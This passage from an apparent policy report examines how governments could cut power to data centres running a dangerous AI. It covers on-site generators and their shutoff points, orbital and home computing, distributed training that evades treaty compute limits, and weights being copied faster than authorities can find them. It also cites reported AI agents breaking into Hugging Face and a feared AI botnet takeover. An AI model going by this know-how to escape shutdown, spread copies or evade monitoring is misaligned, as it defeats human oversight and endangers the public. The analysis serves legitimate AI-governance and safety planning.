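An earlier edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* listed 46 sites with 56 GW, or roughly 30 percent of planned capacity. That total has since grown quickly, but plans for grid-supplied sites have grown even faster. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF found 2 GW of on-site gas generation operating at data centers worldwide and 114 GW planned.

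How much of this will get built is uncertain. Thomas expects around 3 GW in the United States by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the energy investor Jigar Shah doubts much of the planned off-grid capacity will ever be built. But Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding orders for the equipment, which are a stronger commitment than public announcements.

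#### Colossus

xAI, now part of SpaceX, started the trend at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In the summer of 2024 it brought in gas generators on trailers, and the first chips were running about four months after work on the site began. Axios reports that this first data center now has a grid connection.

Its successor, Colossus 2, shows how hard it can be to keep track of on-site power. The computers are in Memphis, but the main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Occam Edge obtained state records showing 60 rented turbines there, with a capacity of 1,445 MW. The plant's permit covers 41 permanent turbines, totaling 1,240 MW, that the company is still installing. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July 2026 regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than twice as many as the company had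 previously acknowledged. Their capacity was about 1,775 MW.

SpaceXAI has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines at its Southaven site by 2027 (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026). In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). An official who relied on that permit in the summer would have had the wrong list of the site's turbines.

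Cutting the gas might not stop the computers immediately, because Colossus also has large batteries. The batteries protect the turbines from the rapid swings in power demand that AI computing causes. Some turbines had already cracked, according to a source in Fortune's *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026).

#### Vantage VA2

The Sterling data center whose diesels ran for almost a day has no grid connection, so the utility can't cut off its power. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* describes 132 MW of gas turbines as the main supply, with diesel generators as backup. Vantage plans to connect the site to the grid later.

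The July failure was a small, unplanned test of cutting off the main power supply at such a site. Axios reports that the gas turbines were down for 24 hours and that the site ran on its diesel generators. Closing a gas valve would presumably have had the same result, so an authority trying to shut down the site would have had to stop the diesels too.

### The switches that remain

Every on-site supply has at least one point where someone can stop it. The times in this table are rough estimates, measured from when the person in control acts. They exclude the time needed to get an order or reach the site.

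| Supply | Where to stop it | Who controls it | Time until it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS batteries | Emergency power-off, or the breakers after the UPS | Site staff; firefighters in an emergency | Seconds; about 5 minutes if left to drain |
| Diesel generators | Engine controls | Site staff | Seconds to minutes |
| Diesel generators | Fuel deliveries | Fuel suppliers; police at the gate | One or two days at full load, possibly months at low load |
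| Gas turbines, gas engines and fuel cells | Plant controls | Plant operator | Minutes |
| Gas turbines, gas engines and fuel cells | Valve on the gas line | Pipeline company or gas utility | Minutes to about an hour |
| Large batteries | Their breakers | Plant operator | Seconds; about 2 hours if left to drain at full power |

Nearly all of the quickest options require the operator's cooperation or physical entry. An operator who cooperates can keep the generators from starting by switching them out of automatic mode before the utility opens its breakers. If the operator refuses, police could enter with a warrant, but they would need an electrician who understands the building, because a large site may have several electrical rooms and dozens of engines.

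An emergency power-off makes it easier to shut down a computer room that has backup power. It is a button or switch, usually near the room's exit, that cuts all power to the room, including power from the UPS. It exists mainly so that firefighters don't have to work around live equipment. Some operators leave it out where the rules allow, because people have pressed it by accident and caused expensive outages. Each one typically covers a single room, so a campus may have dozens. Racks with their own batteries could keep running unless the builder connected those batteries to the emergency power-off.

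Large batteries can run a site for longer than a UPS can. The energy company Williams is building a 350 MW gas plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, for a Meta data center. The project includes batteries that store 678 MWh and can deliver 339 MW. Fully charged, they could run our 300 MW example for more than two hours after the gas stopped.

### A gas valve instead of a breaker

Unlike diesel generators, gas plants usually store hardly any fuel. A mile of 16-inch pipe at 600 pounds per square inch contains about 300,000 cubic feet of gas, measured at normal pressure. Small turbines that produce 300 MW burn about 50,000 cubic feet a minute. If the pipeline company closes a valve a mile away, the remaining gas lasts at most six minutes, or an hour if the valve is ten miles away. The turbines would stop sooner, once the pressure dropped too low.

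Closing the valve can take longer than that. Some valves are remote-controlled, but others have to be closed by hand. US safety rules give operators of newer large pipelines up to 30 minutes after identifying a rupture to close the valves around it, which is a reasonable guide to what a prepared company can do. The crew also has to pick the right valve. Closing a valve on the site's own branch line affects only the site, but closing one on the main pipeline could also cut off homes and power stations.

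Closing a single valve on a gas line can also stop a very large number of generators, which would take a long time to turn off one by one. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will have 813 small gas generators, and a Stargate campus elsewhere in the state will have 620 larger engines. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, also depend on the gas line.

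So an authority can still cut power to a site that runs only on gas, but it has to act through another company, and the cutoff is somewhat slower. Its control is clearly weaker at a site with several supplies, because it has to stop all of them. Colossus combines grid power, gas turbines and batteries, and Vantage VA2 has diesel generators to back up its turbines. Opening the grid breaker at a mixed site might overload the on-site plant and shut it down, but good batteries can prevent that. When Kauai, Hawaii, lost a plant carrying 60 percent of the island's load, batteries responded within 50 milliseconds and customers lost less than 4 percent of their supply, according to Occam Edge.

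Cutting off the gas to an on-site plant also requires a pipeline company to act, and it may never have received an order to cut off a data center. Electric utilities already have orders, control rooms and some practice for disconnecting large customers in a shortage. Federal emergency powers over gas, like those over electricity, mainly cover shortages. Regulators may not know that a plant exists. In September 2026 New Jersey fined a data center in Vineland $1.1 million after a drone revealed 62 unpermitted gas generators, as Hale reports in *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine* (2026).

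Officials who could cut off the gas may also be unwilling to do so. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the Southaven turbines, calling them an unpermitted power plant. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. According to Gaffney, the department argued that shutting down the power source for Colossus 2 would threaten national security. A dangerous AI might change the department's mind, but the government would still have to weigh losing a system it says it relies on.

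Blocking a gas pipeline is much easier before it is built. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas line for Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI that is supposed to run on 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Axios reports that the decision could contribute to a delay of several years.

Grid rules can push developers toward on-site gas plants. Thomas suggests that SB 6, the Texas law on disconnecting large customers in a shortage, may have sped up the move to on-site generation there. If so, a government that wants to keep its ability to cut off power should set the same shutdown requirements for on-site plants as for grid connections. Otherwise, the companies that most want to avoid disconnection have a reason to leave the grid.

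### Nuclear reactors

None of the four operating plants on Cleanview's list is nuclear. The developer Fermi America has announced four large reactors for a campus in Amarillo, Texas, but they are years from getting permits, and its first 2 GW will come entirely from gas. Meta has agreements with several nuclear companies, including one for a 1.2 GW campus of new reactors that might open around 2030.

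Most of the nuclear power that technology companies buy today is delivered over the grid under contract, rather than over a private wire. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner plans to restart. The plant will feed the grid, and the purchase will offset electricity that Microsoft's data centers use in Virginia and Illinois, according to The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026). Such a deal doesn't protect a data center from disconnection, because its electricity still arrives through the same grid breakers.

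Withholding fuel deliveries would not quickly stop an on-site reactor, since a conventional reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings. In other ways, a reactor would be easier to stop than a field of diesel generators. Three Mile Island's control room has a red button that shuts down the reactor, and a second button as a backup. A reactor also needs licensed operators, and in the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down. However, that authority is meant for nuclear safety, and supplying a dangerous AI doesn't make a well-run reactor unsafe. Opening the breakers between the reactor and the computers would work just as well as shutting down the reactor, but any backup generators would still have to be stopped separately.

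### Solar power in orbit

A data center in orbit would have no grid connection or fuel line to cut, and no one could walk in to shut it down. In a suitable orbit, its solar panels would be in sunlight almost all the time. Sunlight near Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, so at 25 percent efficiency a 300 MW site would need nearly a square kilometer of panels.

Nobody is known to have built anything close to that. In 2025 a Chinese group launched 12 small computing satellites with about as much processing power as a few H100 chips, and the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. For now, an authority looking for large-scale AI computation can expect to find it on the ground.

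If large orbital sites are built, the main way to turn them off will be a radio command from the company that operates them. A command can reach a satellite within seconds if a ground station is in view or another satellite relays the signal. But it works only if the satellite's software accepts it, whereas opening a breaker cuts power regardless of the software. A government could also order ground stations to stop exchanging data with the satellites. That would cut off users and keep the AI from acting on Earth through those stations, but the chips would keep running while sunlight reached the panels. A government that licenses the launches could require every satellite to carry a shutdown circuit independent of its main computers. It would have to do so before launch, because the circuit would be hard to install in orbit.

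## Computation that keeps running elsewhere

Even if a government cut grid power to every large AI site in the country and stopped the generators and gas plants that supply them, the model could still be running in a data center abroad, in a small commercial building or on home computers. Copies of its weights could also be stored on drives that need no electricity. These cases differ greatly in how much computation they can support.

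The United States could stop more AI computation than any other country. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went there, and about 10 percent went to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the country's share of new computing power reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

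But Epoch's 86 tracked large sites hold only 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Even if all of them were in the United States, and some are not, stopping them would leave more than half of the total running:

| Where the computing power is | Share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Tracked large sites in the United States | At most 44% |
| Everything else in the United States | At least 28% |
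| China | About 10% |
| All other countries | About 18% |

The shares are rough because the table combines two separate estimates, and because some of what the second row counts is in large sites that Epoch AI hasn't cataloged yet. Smuggling adds a little to China's share. Epoch AI cites an estimate of more than 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, but thinks smuggling is unlikely to amount to the millions of chips that would change the balance.

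### Data centers abroad

The 28 percent outside the United States is a lot of computing power. Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) estimates that the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would leave about 4.8 million abroad, and that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the rest of the world now has about as much computing power as the whole world had a year ago, when leading models were already running on it.

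Even one modest foreign site would have more than enough computing power to run a trained model. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is equivalent to about 66 MW of Colossus 2's equipment, or more than 600 racks.

An American utility can't cut off power in Inner Mongolia, and Colgan and colleagues limit their study to authority within the United States. But the American government has some reach abroad through the companies that own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies can remotely turn off machines in their foreign data centers, and an American court could order them to.

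To cut power to sites beyond its own reach, the US government would have to persuade another government to act. That government would need the legal power to cut off a site, and it might suspect that the United States, as a rival, was exaggerating the danger to slow it down. An agreement to cut power would be of little use unless it was made before the emergency.

### Small commercial sites

Memory limits how small a site can be and still run a given model. A model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chips have to read its weights again for each token. The weights therefore need to be in fast memory next to the chips.

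The leading American developers don't publish the size of their models. As a yardstick, Intelligibberish (2026), a technology blog, gives about a trillion weights for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, a trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB). An operator can compress them by rounding each weight to fewer bits. At 4 bits the same model takes up

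10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

Rounding to 4 bits usually reduces quality slightly, and rounding much further reduces it severely. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB of fast memory, so it can hold one compressed copy with 140 GB left for the conversations in progress. With its cooling, the server draws about 13 kW, as much as eleven American homes.

A site that runs a leading model can therefore be thousands of times smaller than the site that trained it. Colgan and colleagues call the places that could run a system "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than those that could have produced it. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers in the United States alone. Most don't specialize in AI, but many have room for a few such servers, as do universities and ordinary companies. Epoch AI estimates that users other than the famous AI companies probably account for most AI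 computing power, so shutting those companies down would not be enough either.

The rules that make large sites easier to disconnect mostly don't apply here, because the Texas law covers customers of at least 75 MW and NERC's draft registration rules start at 50 MW. A government could order every owner of AI servers to turn them off, and most would presumably obey. It would then have to look for the few who didn't through the slow checks of meter data and buildings described earlier.

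### Home computers

The best gaming cards have 32 GB of fast memory, and most have considerably less. A model with 27 billion weights needs 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is too much, but only 13.5 GB at 4 bits. A top card can read its memory at about 1,800 GB a second, so it could go through the 4-bit weights about 130 times a second, producing at most one token each time. If the weights don't fit, the computer has to fetch some from its ordinary memory, which is often more than ten times slower.

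Several capable models of 2026 are small enough to run on a single card. Neoteric (2026), another technology blog, names two from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion weights. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion but is faster because it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It runs on a computer with 22 GB of suitable memory. Kimi K2.6 is far too large for a single card, and Intelligibberish reports that DeepSeek V4-Flash is also too large.

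These small models are noticeably weaker than the best ones. Neoteric gives Qwen3.6-27B 77.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 87.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both models came out in April, and the leading companies have since released newer ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real gap may be longer, because developers tend to tune small models for particular tests.

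The best downloadable models of any size are closer to the frontier, and have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In hacking ability, the gap is six to seven months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). Small models will probably keep improving too. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that in about 18 months a model running on a single 32 GB card will match GLM 5.2, one of the large open models of 2026.

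A model still running on a home computer after a power cut would most likely be one that its owner could have downloaded anyway. An escaped frontier model would probably be too large for one home computer, unless it ran across several at once.

#### Splitting a model across homes

A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, so an operator can give each computer a few consecutive layers and have it pass the result to the next. A 500 GB model needs at least sixteen 32 GB cards. The results passed between computers are small enough for a home internet connection to carry easily.

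Delay is the main problem. Each token has to pass through all sixteen computers in turn, and the model can't start the next token until it has finished the last one. If each hop between homes takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes

16 × 0.05 seconds = 0.8 seconds

A thousand-word answer is about 1,300 tokens, so it would take more than 17 minutes, compared with about ten seconds in a data center. Petals, a volunteer project that began in 2022, ran a model with 176 billion weights on gaming cards in this way, at roughly one token a second.

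The computers can work on other requests while one token is in transit, so their total output falls less than the speed of a single answer does. But the chain breaks whenever somebody turns off a PC, unless another machine has the same layers ready.

#### Replacing a gigawatt

Suppose someone wanted to replace a whole 1 GW site with gaming PCs that draw 400 watts each. Judged by electricity alone, that takes

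1,000,000,000 W / 400 W = 2.5 million PCs

The real number is much higher because a data center gets more computation from each watt. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists a 72-chip rack with the computing power of about 164 H100s, so a gigawatt of these racks equals about 1.5 million H100s. If a 400-watt PC does a tenth as many calculations as an H100, which is generous for a mid-range card, replacing the site takes about 15 million PCs.

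Criminals have hijacked millions of devices before. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) describes several botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that follow remote commands. Mirai peaked at more than 600,000 devices in 2016. In March 2026, police in three countries moved against four others that had together infected more than 3 million devices. That is more than the 2.5 million above, but most of those devices were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, which have far too little memory to run a capable model.

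### Weights in storage

A 500 GB model file fits on a pocket-sized drive. It uses no electricity there, so no one can find it by searching power data, and cutting the power doesn't affect it. But the model can't answer a question or attack anyone until a person or a program loads it onto enough chips.

An authority's control over stored copies of a model depends on who made them. A developer knows where its own backups are, and a court could order the company to lock them away. Nobody can say where a thief has put a stolen copy. No authority can realistically recall a model that anyone may download. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two such models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models that earn Anthropic most of its money. A power cut can limit how many copies of these models are running, but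 it can't make them unavailable.

Stored copies are therefore mainly a problem for the end of a power cut, when someone could load them again.

### Training on scattered islands

Training is much harder to scatter than inference, partly because it needs more memory. Besides the weights, the computers have to store corrections to the weights and other working figures. In Rahman's examples, 16 H100s with 1,280 GB of memory in total can train a model of at most 91 billion weights, which works out to about 14 bytes per weight. At that rate, a 32 GB gaming card could train a model of about 2 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

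The other reason is communication. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, over links thousands of times faster than a home connection. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to make these exchanges rare. Their method, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced, works like this:

1. Every island starts with the same weights and trains on its own share of the text for many steps, without contacting the others.
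2. Each island subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
3. The islands share these differences and average them.
4. They use the average to update the starting weights, then begin the next round from the result.

If *k* islands start from weights θ, and island *i* finishes the round with weights θ<sub>i</sub>, the average difference is

Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ (θ − θ<sub>i</sub>)

The update moves the shared weights in the opposite direction to Δ and carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. With eight islands, Douillard and colleagues got a model as good as one from ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. Training also worked well when islands dropped out or joined partway through.

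*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of DiLoCo, which lets islands work at their own pace. According to Rahman, it combines updates as soon as enough islands have sent them, and it can mix different kinds of chips. Cutting power to one island would slow such a run slightly. To stop the run, an authority would have to cut power to most of the islands at about the same time. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections for the same reason.

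Nobody has yet published a training run of this kind near the frontier. Rahman names Covenant-72B as the largest as of May 2026. It has 72.7 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, about a two-hundredth of a recent run for a leading model. It performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. But the run showed that slow connections need not waste much time. The chips spent 94.5 percent of their time calculating, and the islands compressed their updates 146-fold with hardly any loss of quality.

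A developer could also spread training over a few very large sites. Rahman cites a design by Sevilla and Troynikov for 23 data centers that together draw 10 GW and are linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. Sites that large are easy to find and disconnect, but one government could stop all of them only if they were all in its territory.

#### How far Rahman thinks it can go

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty with the 16-H100 monitoring limit. The study examines whether a wealthy developer could evade that treaty by training on many islands, each just under the limit. It assumes poor conditions for the developer, with a 100-megabit internet connection, a 100-millisecond delay, and a government that is actively searching. It also assumes the developer has about two years.

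Rahman's simulation works out how many calculations the islands can do, then subtracts what they lose by training separately. Exchanging updates infrequently reduces the total by 2 to 10 percent, and compressing the updates reduces it by about 1 percent. Most of the loss comes from averaging the islands' models, because islands that train on different text drift toward different solutions, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. With many islands, averaging can waste up to 85 percent of the work.

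A second adjustment accounts for model size. An island with little memory can train only a small model, and beyond a certain point more training barely improves it. The last column of the table gives the size of a well-planned run in a single data center that would produce an equally good model.

| Calculations, after losses from working apart | Islands | Cost of hardware | Equivalent run in one data center |
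|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The first row shows that two islands and $1.6 million would be enough to break the treaty's ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The last row is much more reassuring. For $3.8 billion, the developer gets a model that a data center could match with a fifth as many calculations. That is about as many as Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

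The losses also make a large secret run easier to find, because the developer needs more islands to make up for them. Parshall estimates that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would need about 130 islands and scales that number in direct proportion to the size of the run, which in effect assumes that islands lose nothing by working apart. If the developer needs 4,706 islands, then by the same formula about 150 random visits among the 235,000 possible hosts would give a 95 percent chance of finding one.

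These figures are least certain at the top of the range. Rahman based the main loss estimates on experiments with at most 16 islands and models of at most 16 billion weights. The largest run in the table has nearly 300 times as many islands. Under cautious assumptions about splitting one model over eight islands, the quality-adjusted result for 2,000 islands falls by about half. Rahman also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of words and word fragments of fresh text for training. The two-year limit depends on a treaty that has already slowed progress elsewhere, but six months would be enough to break the limits in the first rows.

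Rahman concludes that scattered training gets around rules that rely only on registering large groups of chips, but that governments can still enforce limits if they track chips, reward informers and make surprise inspections. The study also recommends limiting memory. Fifty older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but three times the memory, so they can train a larger model. A memory limit that closed this gap would raise the cost of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run by about half.

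*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also cites a skeptic, Mueller, who argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so controlling AI would mean controlling all such computing.

Rahman's numbers are mostly encouraging for an emergency power cut. A developer that loses its large sites can't simply continue a leading training run elsewhere. It would first have to buy and install thousands of small groups of chips, then wait months or years for a worse model. Training spread across many small sites is a bigger threat to a ban that has to last for years.

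### Whether a scattered system is still dangerous

People disagree about how much a power cut achieves if some copies of an AI system keep running elsewhere. Some argue that it leaves a dangerous system still running, with good reason to hide. Others argue that a system reduced to scattered hardware loses most of its speed and most of its copies, and therefore most of its ability to do harm.

If a 1 GW site has nearly 10,000 racks, each rack runs nine copies of a model, and each copy handles 50 conversations or tasks at once, the site handles more than 4 million at a time. One surviving eight-chip server handles 50. Losing the site would severely limit a system that needs to run millions of tasks at once, for example to do research on its own successor.

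Some serious harm takes far less computation than a large site provides. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. At $2.50 an hour per rented chip, that pays for about two days on one eight-chip server. At 50 agents per server, a swarm of 5,000 agents needs 100 servers, which draw about 1.3 MW with cooling, no more than a large hospital.

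The second view is therefore fairly convincing for home computers, where a large model would be slow and unreliable. It is much weaker for small commercial sites and data centers abroad, where surviving copies would run at full speed.

#### Amodei's botnet

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a prominent version of the fear that AI could spread beyond anyone's control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and imagines a swarm with similar aims but greater abilities. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm might take over the whole internet through a lasting botnet. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

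*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, replied in effect that a swarm of AI agents doesn't need the whole internet and could do many billions of dollars' worth of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that in 2024 one faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

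Ortutay also quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist, who says the agents in these incidents did what they had learned in training and that the security around them was lax. This is a fair objection to calling the agents rebellious, but it has little bearing on whether cutting the power would stop them.

Whether a power cut would stop the agents depends on where their models run, which Amodei's warning doesn't specify. An agent consists of a large model and a small program that carries out the model's commands. Almost any hijacked device can run the small program, but not the model. If the models are in a few data centers, shutting those down would leave the botnet without direction, though simple malicious programs already on the devices could keep running. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Sabin that an AI swarm's need for models and computing power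 is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". This control is weaker if the swarm uses downloadable models on rented or stolen servers, because no single company can then cut it off.

#### A race between copying and finding

Colgan and colleagues caution that cutting power is unlikely to work if the agent moves faster than people can find it and order a shutdown, and this applies to all of these cases. They add that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. That is more plausible for the small program than for the model, because a leading model needs so much memory.

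At 10 gigabits a second, a speed many data centers can manage, copying a 500 GB model file to another site takes less than seven minutes, which is faster than any of the legal orders described earlier. At 57 megabits a second, the average upload speed of an American internet connection, it takes nearly 20 hours. A developer can therefore gain considerable time by limiting how much data may leave the building that holds the weights. The copy also needs suitable chips to run on, and finding them may well take longer than sending the file.

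If copies keep spreading after the first cut, the authority has to find them faster than they multiply. Suppose the number of running copies grows by a factor *g* between one round of shutdowns and the next, and each round finds a fraction *f* of them. The number then changes each round by a factor of

*g* × (1 − *f*)

If the copies double between rounds and the authority finds 60 percent of them, their number is multiplied by 0.8 each round and slowly shrinks. If it finds only 40 percent, the number is multiplied by 1.2 and grows, however many sites the authority shuts down. Cutting power to the large sites first leaves fewer copies to find and less hardware for new ones. This advantage lasts only if the authority immediately starts searching for the remaining copies.

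## What else loses service, and how long the power can stay off

A power cut aimed at an AI also affects everyone else who depends on the same building or grid. If the cut covers one data center, some of the building's other customers lose service. If it covers every large AI site in a country, hospitals, courts and banks far away may lose systems they use every day. If it covers whole areas of the grid, people are likely to die.

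### One data center

In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the grid supply to a Google data center in London. Batteries and generators normally take over, but misconfigured controls at the site delayed the return of power. Some of Google's cloud services in the region had problems for about six hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists banks, courts, hospitals and thousands of businesses among those affected, including HSBC, Lloyds Bank and the Royal Mail. The failure hit databases and the software that runs and connects customers' programs, so customers whose own computers were working could still be unable to look up a record.

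The building was one of three "availability zones" in Google's London region. Each zone has its own power supply, so that a fault in one doesn't stop the others. An application designed to run in several zones can continue when one fails (Uptime Institute, *Cloud availability improved in 2025*, 2026). A hospital that has paid for this might hardly notice a power cut, but one that runs its records system only in the affected zone would lose access to it. An AI agent that rents machines from the same provider can use the same protection, so the provider has to block the agent's account before the utility opens the breakers. Otherwise, the provider's software may restart the agent in another zone.

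In March 2026, objects struck an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, and the fire department turned off both the grid power and the generators, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. An AI didn't prompt the shutdown, but it shows that a public body can cut a large site's backup power when the danger is obvious and the operator doesn't object. The harm extended beyond one building. Customers had outages in two of the region's zones, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was also down, according to webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026), although the bank did not directly blame Amazon.

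The cost of such a cut depends mostly on who else is in the building. Haranas cites an estimate by the software company New Relic that a high-impact outage costs a business an average of $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, a six-hour cut would cost one badly affected company about $11 million, and a hundred such companies $1.1 billion. Even if officials were certain they had the right building, the earlier formula for deciding whether to act would justify a $1.1 billion cut with an even chance of working only if the AI would otherwise do more than $2.2 billion of harm. Most outages cost each company much less. In an Uptime Institute survey that Haranas also cites, only 57 percent of operators said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000.

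Cutting power to a hall that only trains models deprives its owner of computing time, but no hospital loses access to its records. Such a cut is therefore much easier to justify than one at a general cloud site, where an agent like the one in the Brown example would be running.

### Every large AI site in a country

No government has turned off all of a country's large AI sites, but a Microsoft failure in November 2026 gives some idea of how many people a shutdown might affect. The failure lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), and disrupted organizations in at least 74 countries, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026). Governments, courts, hospitals and universities lost email, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments,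 courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Many also lost access to shared files and to Teams, which they use for calls and messages.

The cause was a software defect, not a loss of power. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers when North American traffic reached its daily peak. The defect made overloaded servers stop responding, and the system automatically moved their traffic to others. A large power cut could start a similar chain of failures by suddenly shifting work to the sites that still had power.

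This comparison could overstate or understate the disruption. Turning off AI chips might not affect ordinary email, if it runs in other buildings. But the Microsoft failure didn't affect most of the world's cloud computing, so customers could switch to another company's services. After a nationwide power cut, those services might be down too.

The people responding to the emergency would have the same problem. Haranas reports that the Microsoft failure affected police departments, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic. An authority would probably want to call engineers at those two AI companies. Officials who plan to cut off large cloud sites need a way to communicate with each other that doesn't depend on those sites.

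Moving essential services abroad beforehand would help, but the law may forbid it. After the strikes in the Gulf, Amazon told customers to move their work to other parts of the world. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that many government agencies, banks and healthcare providers must follow strict rules about where they keep their data. A government could suspend those rules in an emergency, but there may not be enough time then to copy a hospital's records to another continent.

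### Whole areas of the grid

An authority might consider blacking out a whole area if it knew roughly where an AI was running but not in which buildings. Most of the power it cut would have gone to other users. In PJM's region, for example, large computing sites draw only about a tenth of the power, and homes, factories and everything else draw the rest.

A blackout would harm the public before it stopped a data center. Most homes would lose power at once, but a typical data center has diesel for a day or two and could keep a few racks running for weeks. The blackout would have to last until that diesel ran out, and by then many hospitals and water utilities would also be running low on backup fuel.

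Two large blackouts show the harm a widespread power cut might cause. The 2003 blackout was an accident that spread from Ohio through the northeastern United States and Ontario. In February 2021, Texas grid operators deliberately cut off customers during a severe freeze because the grid was running out of power.

| | Northeast, August 2003 | Texas, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People without power | About 50 million | At least 4.5 million |
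| Duration | Hours for many, more than two days for some | Up to four days |
| Deaths | About 90 in New York City, by one later estimate | 246, by the state's count for the whole storm |
| Cost | $4–10 billion in the United States | $80–130 billion, by a Federal Reserve estimate |

Most of the people who died in Texas died of cold, many of them in homes without heating because the power was off. The death count and the cost also include harm that the storm would have caused without the blackout. The season and length of a blackout matter as much as the number of people it affects.

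#### Why a dead grid is slow to restart

Most power plants need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. If the whole grid is dead, operators have to perform what engineers call a blackstart:

1. They start a plant that needs no outside power, often a hydroelectric plant or a small diesel generator.
2. They send its output along an isolated line to start a larger plant.
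3. They connect customers in blocks, so that the load grows with the supply.
4. They join the resulting island of working grid to its neighbors, after matching their voltage, frequency and timing.

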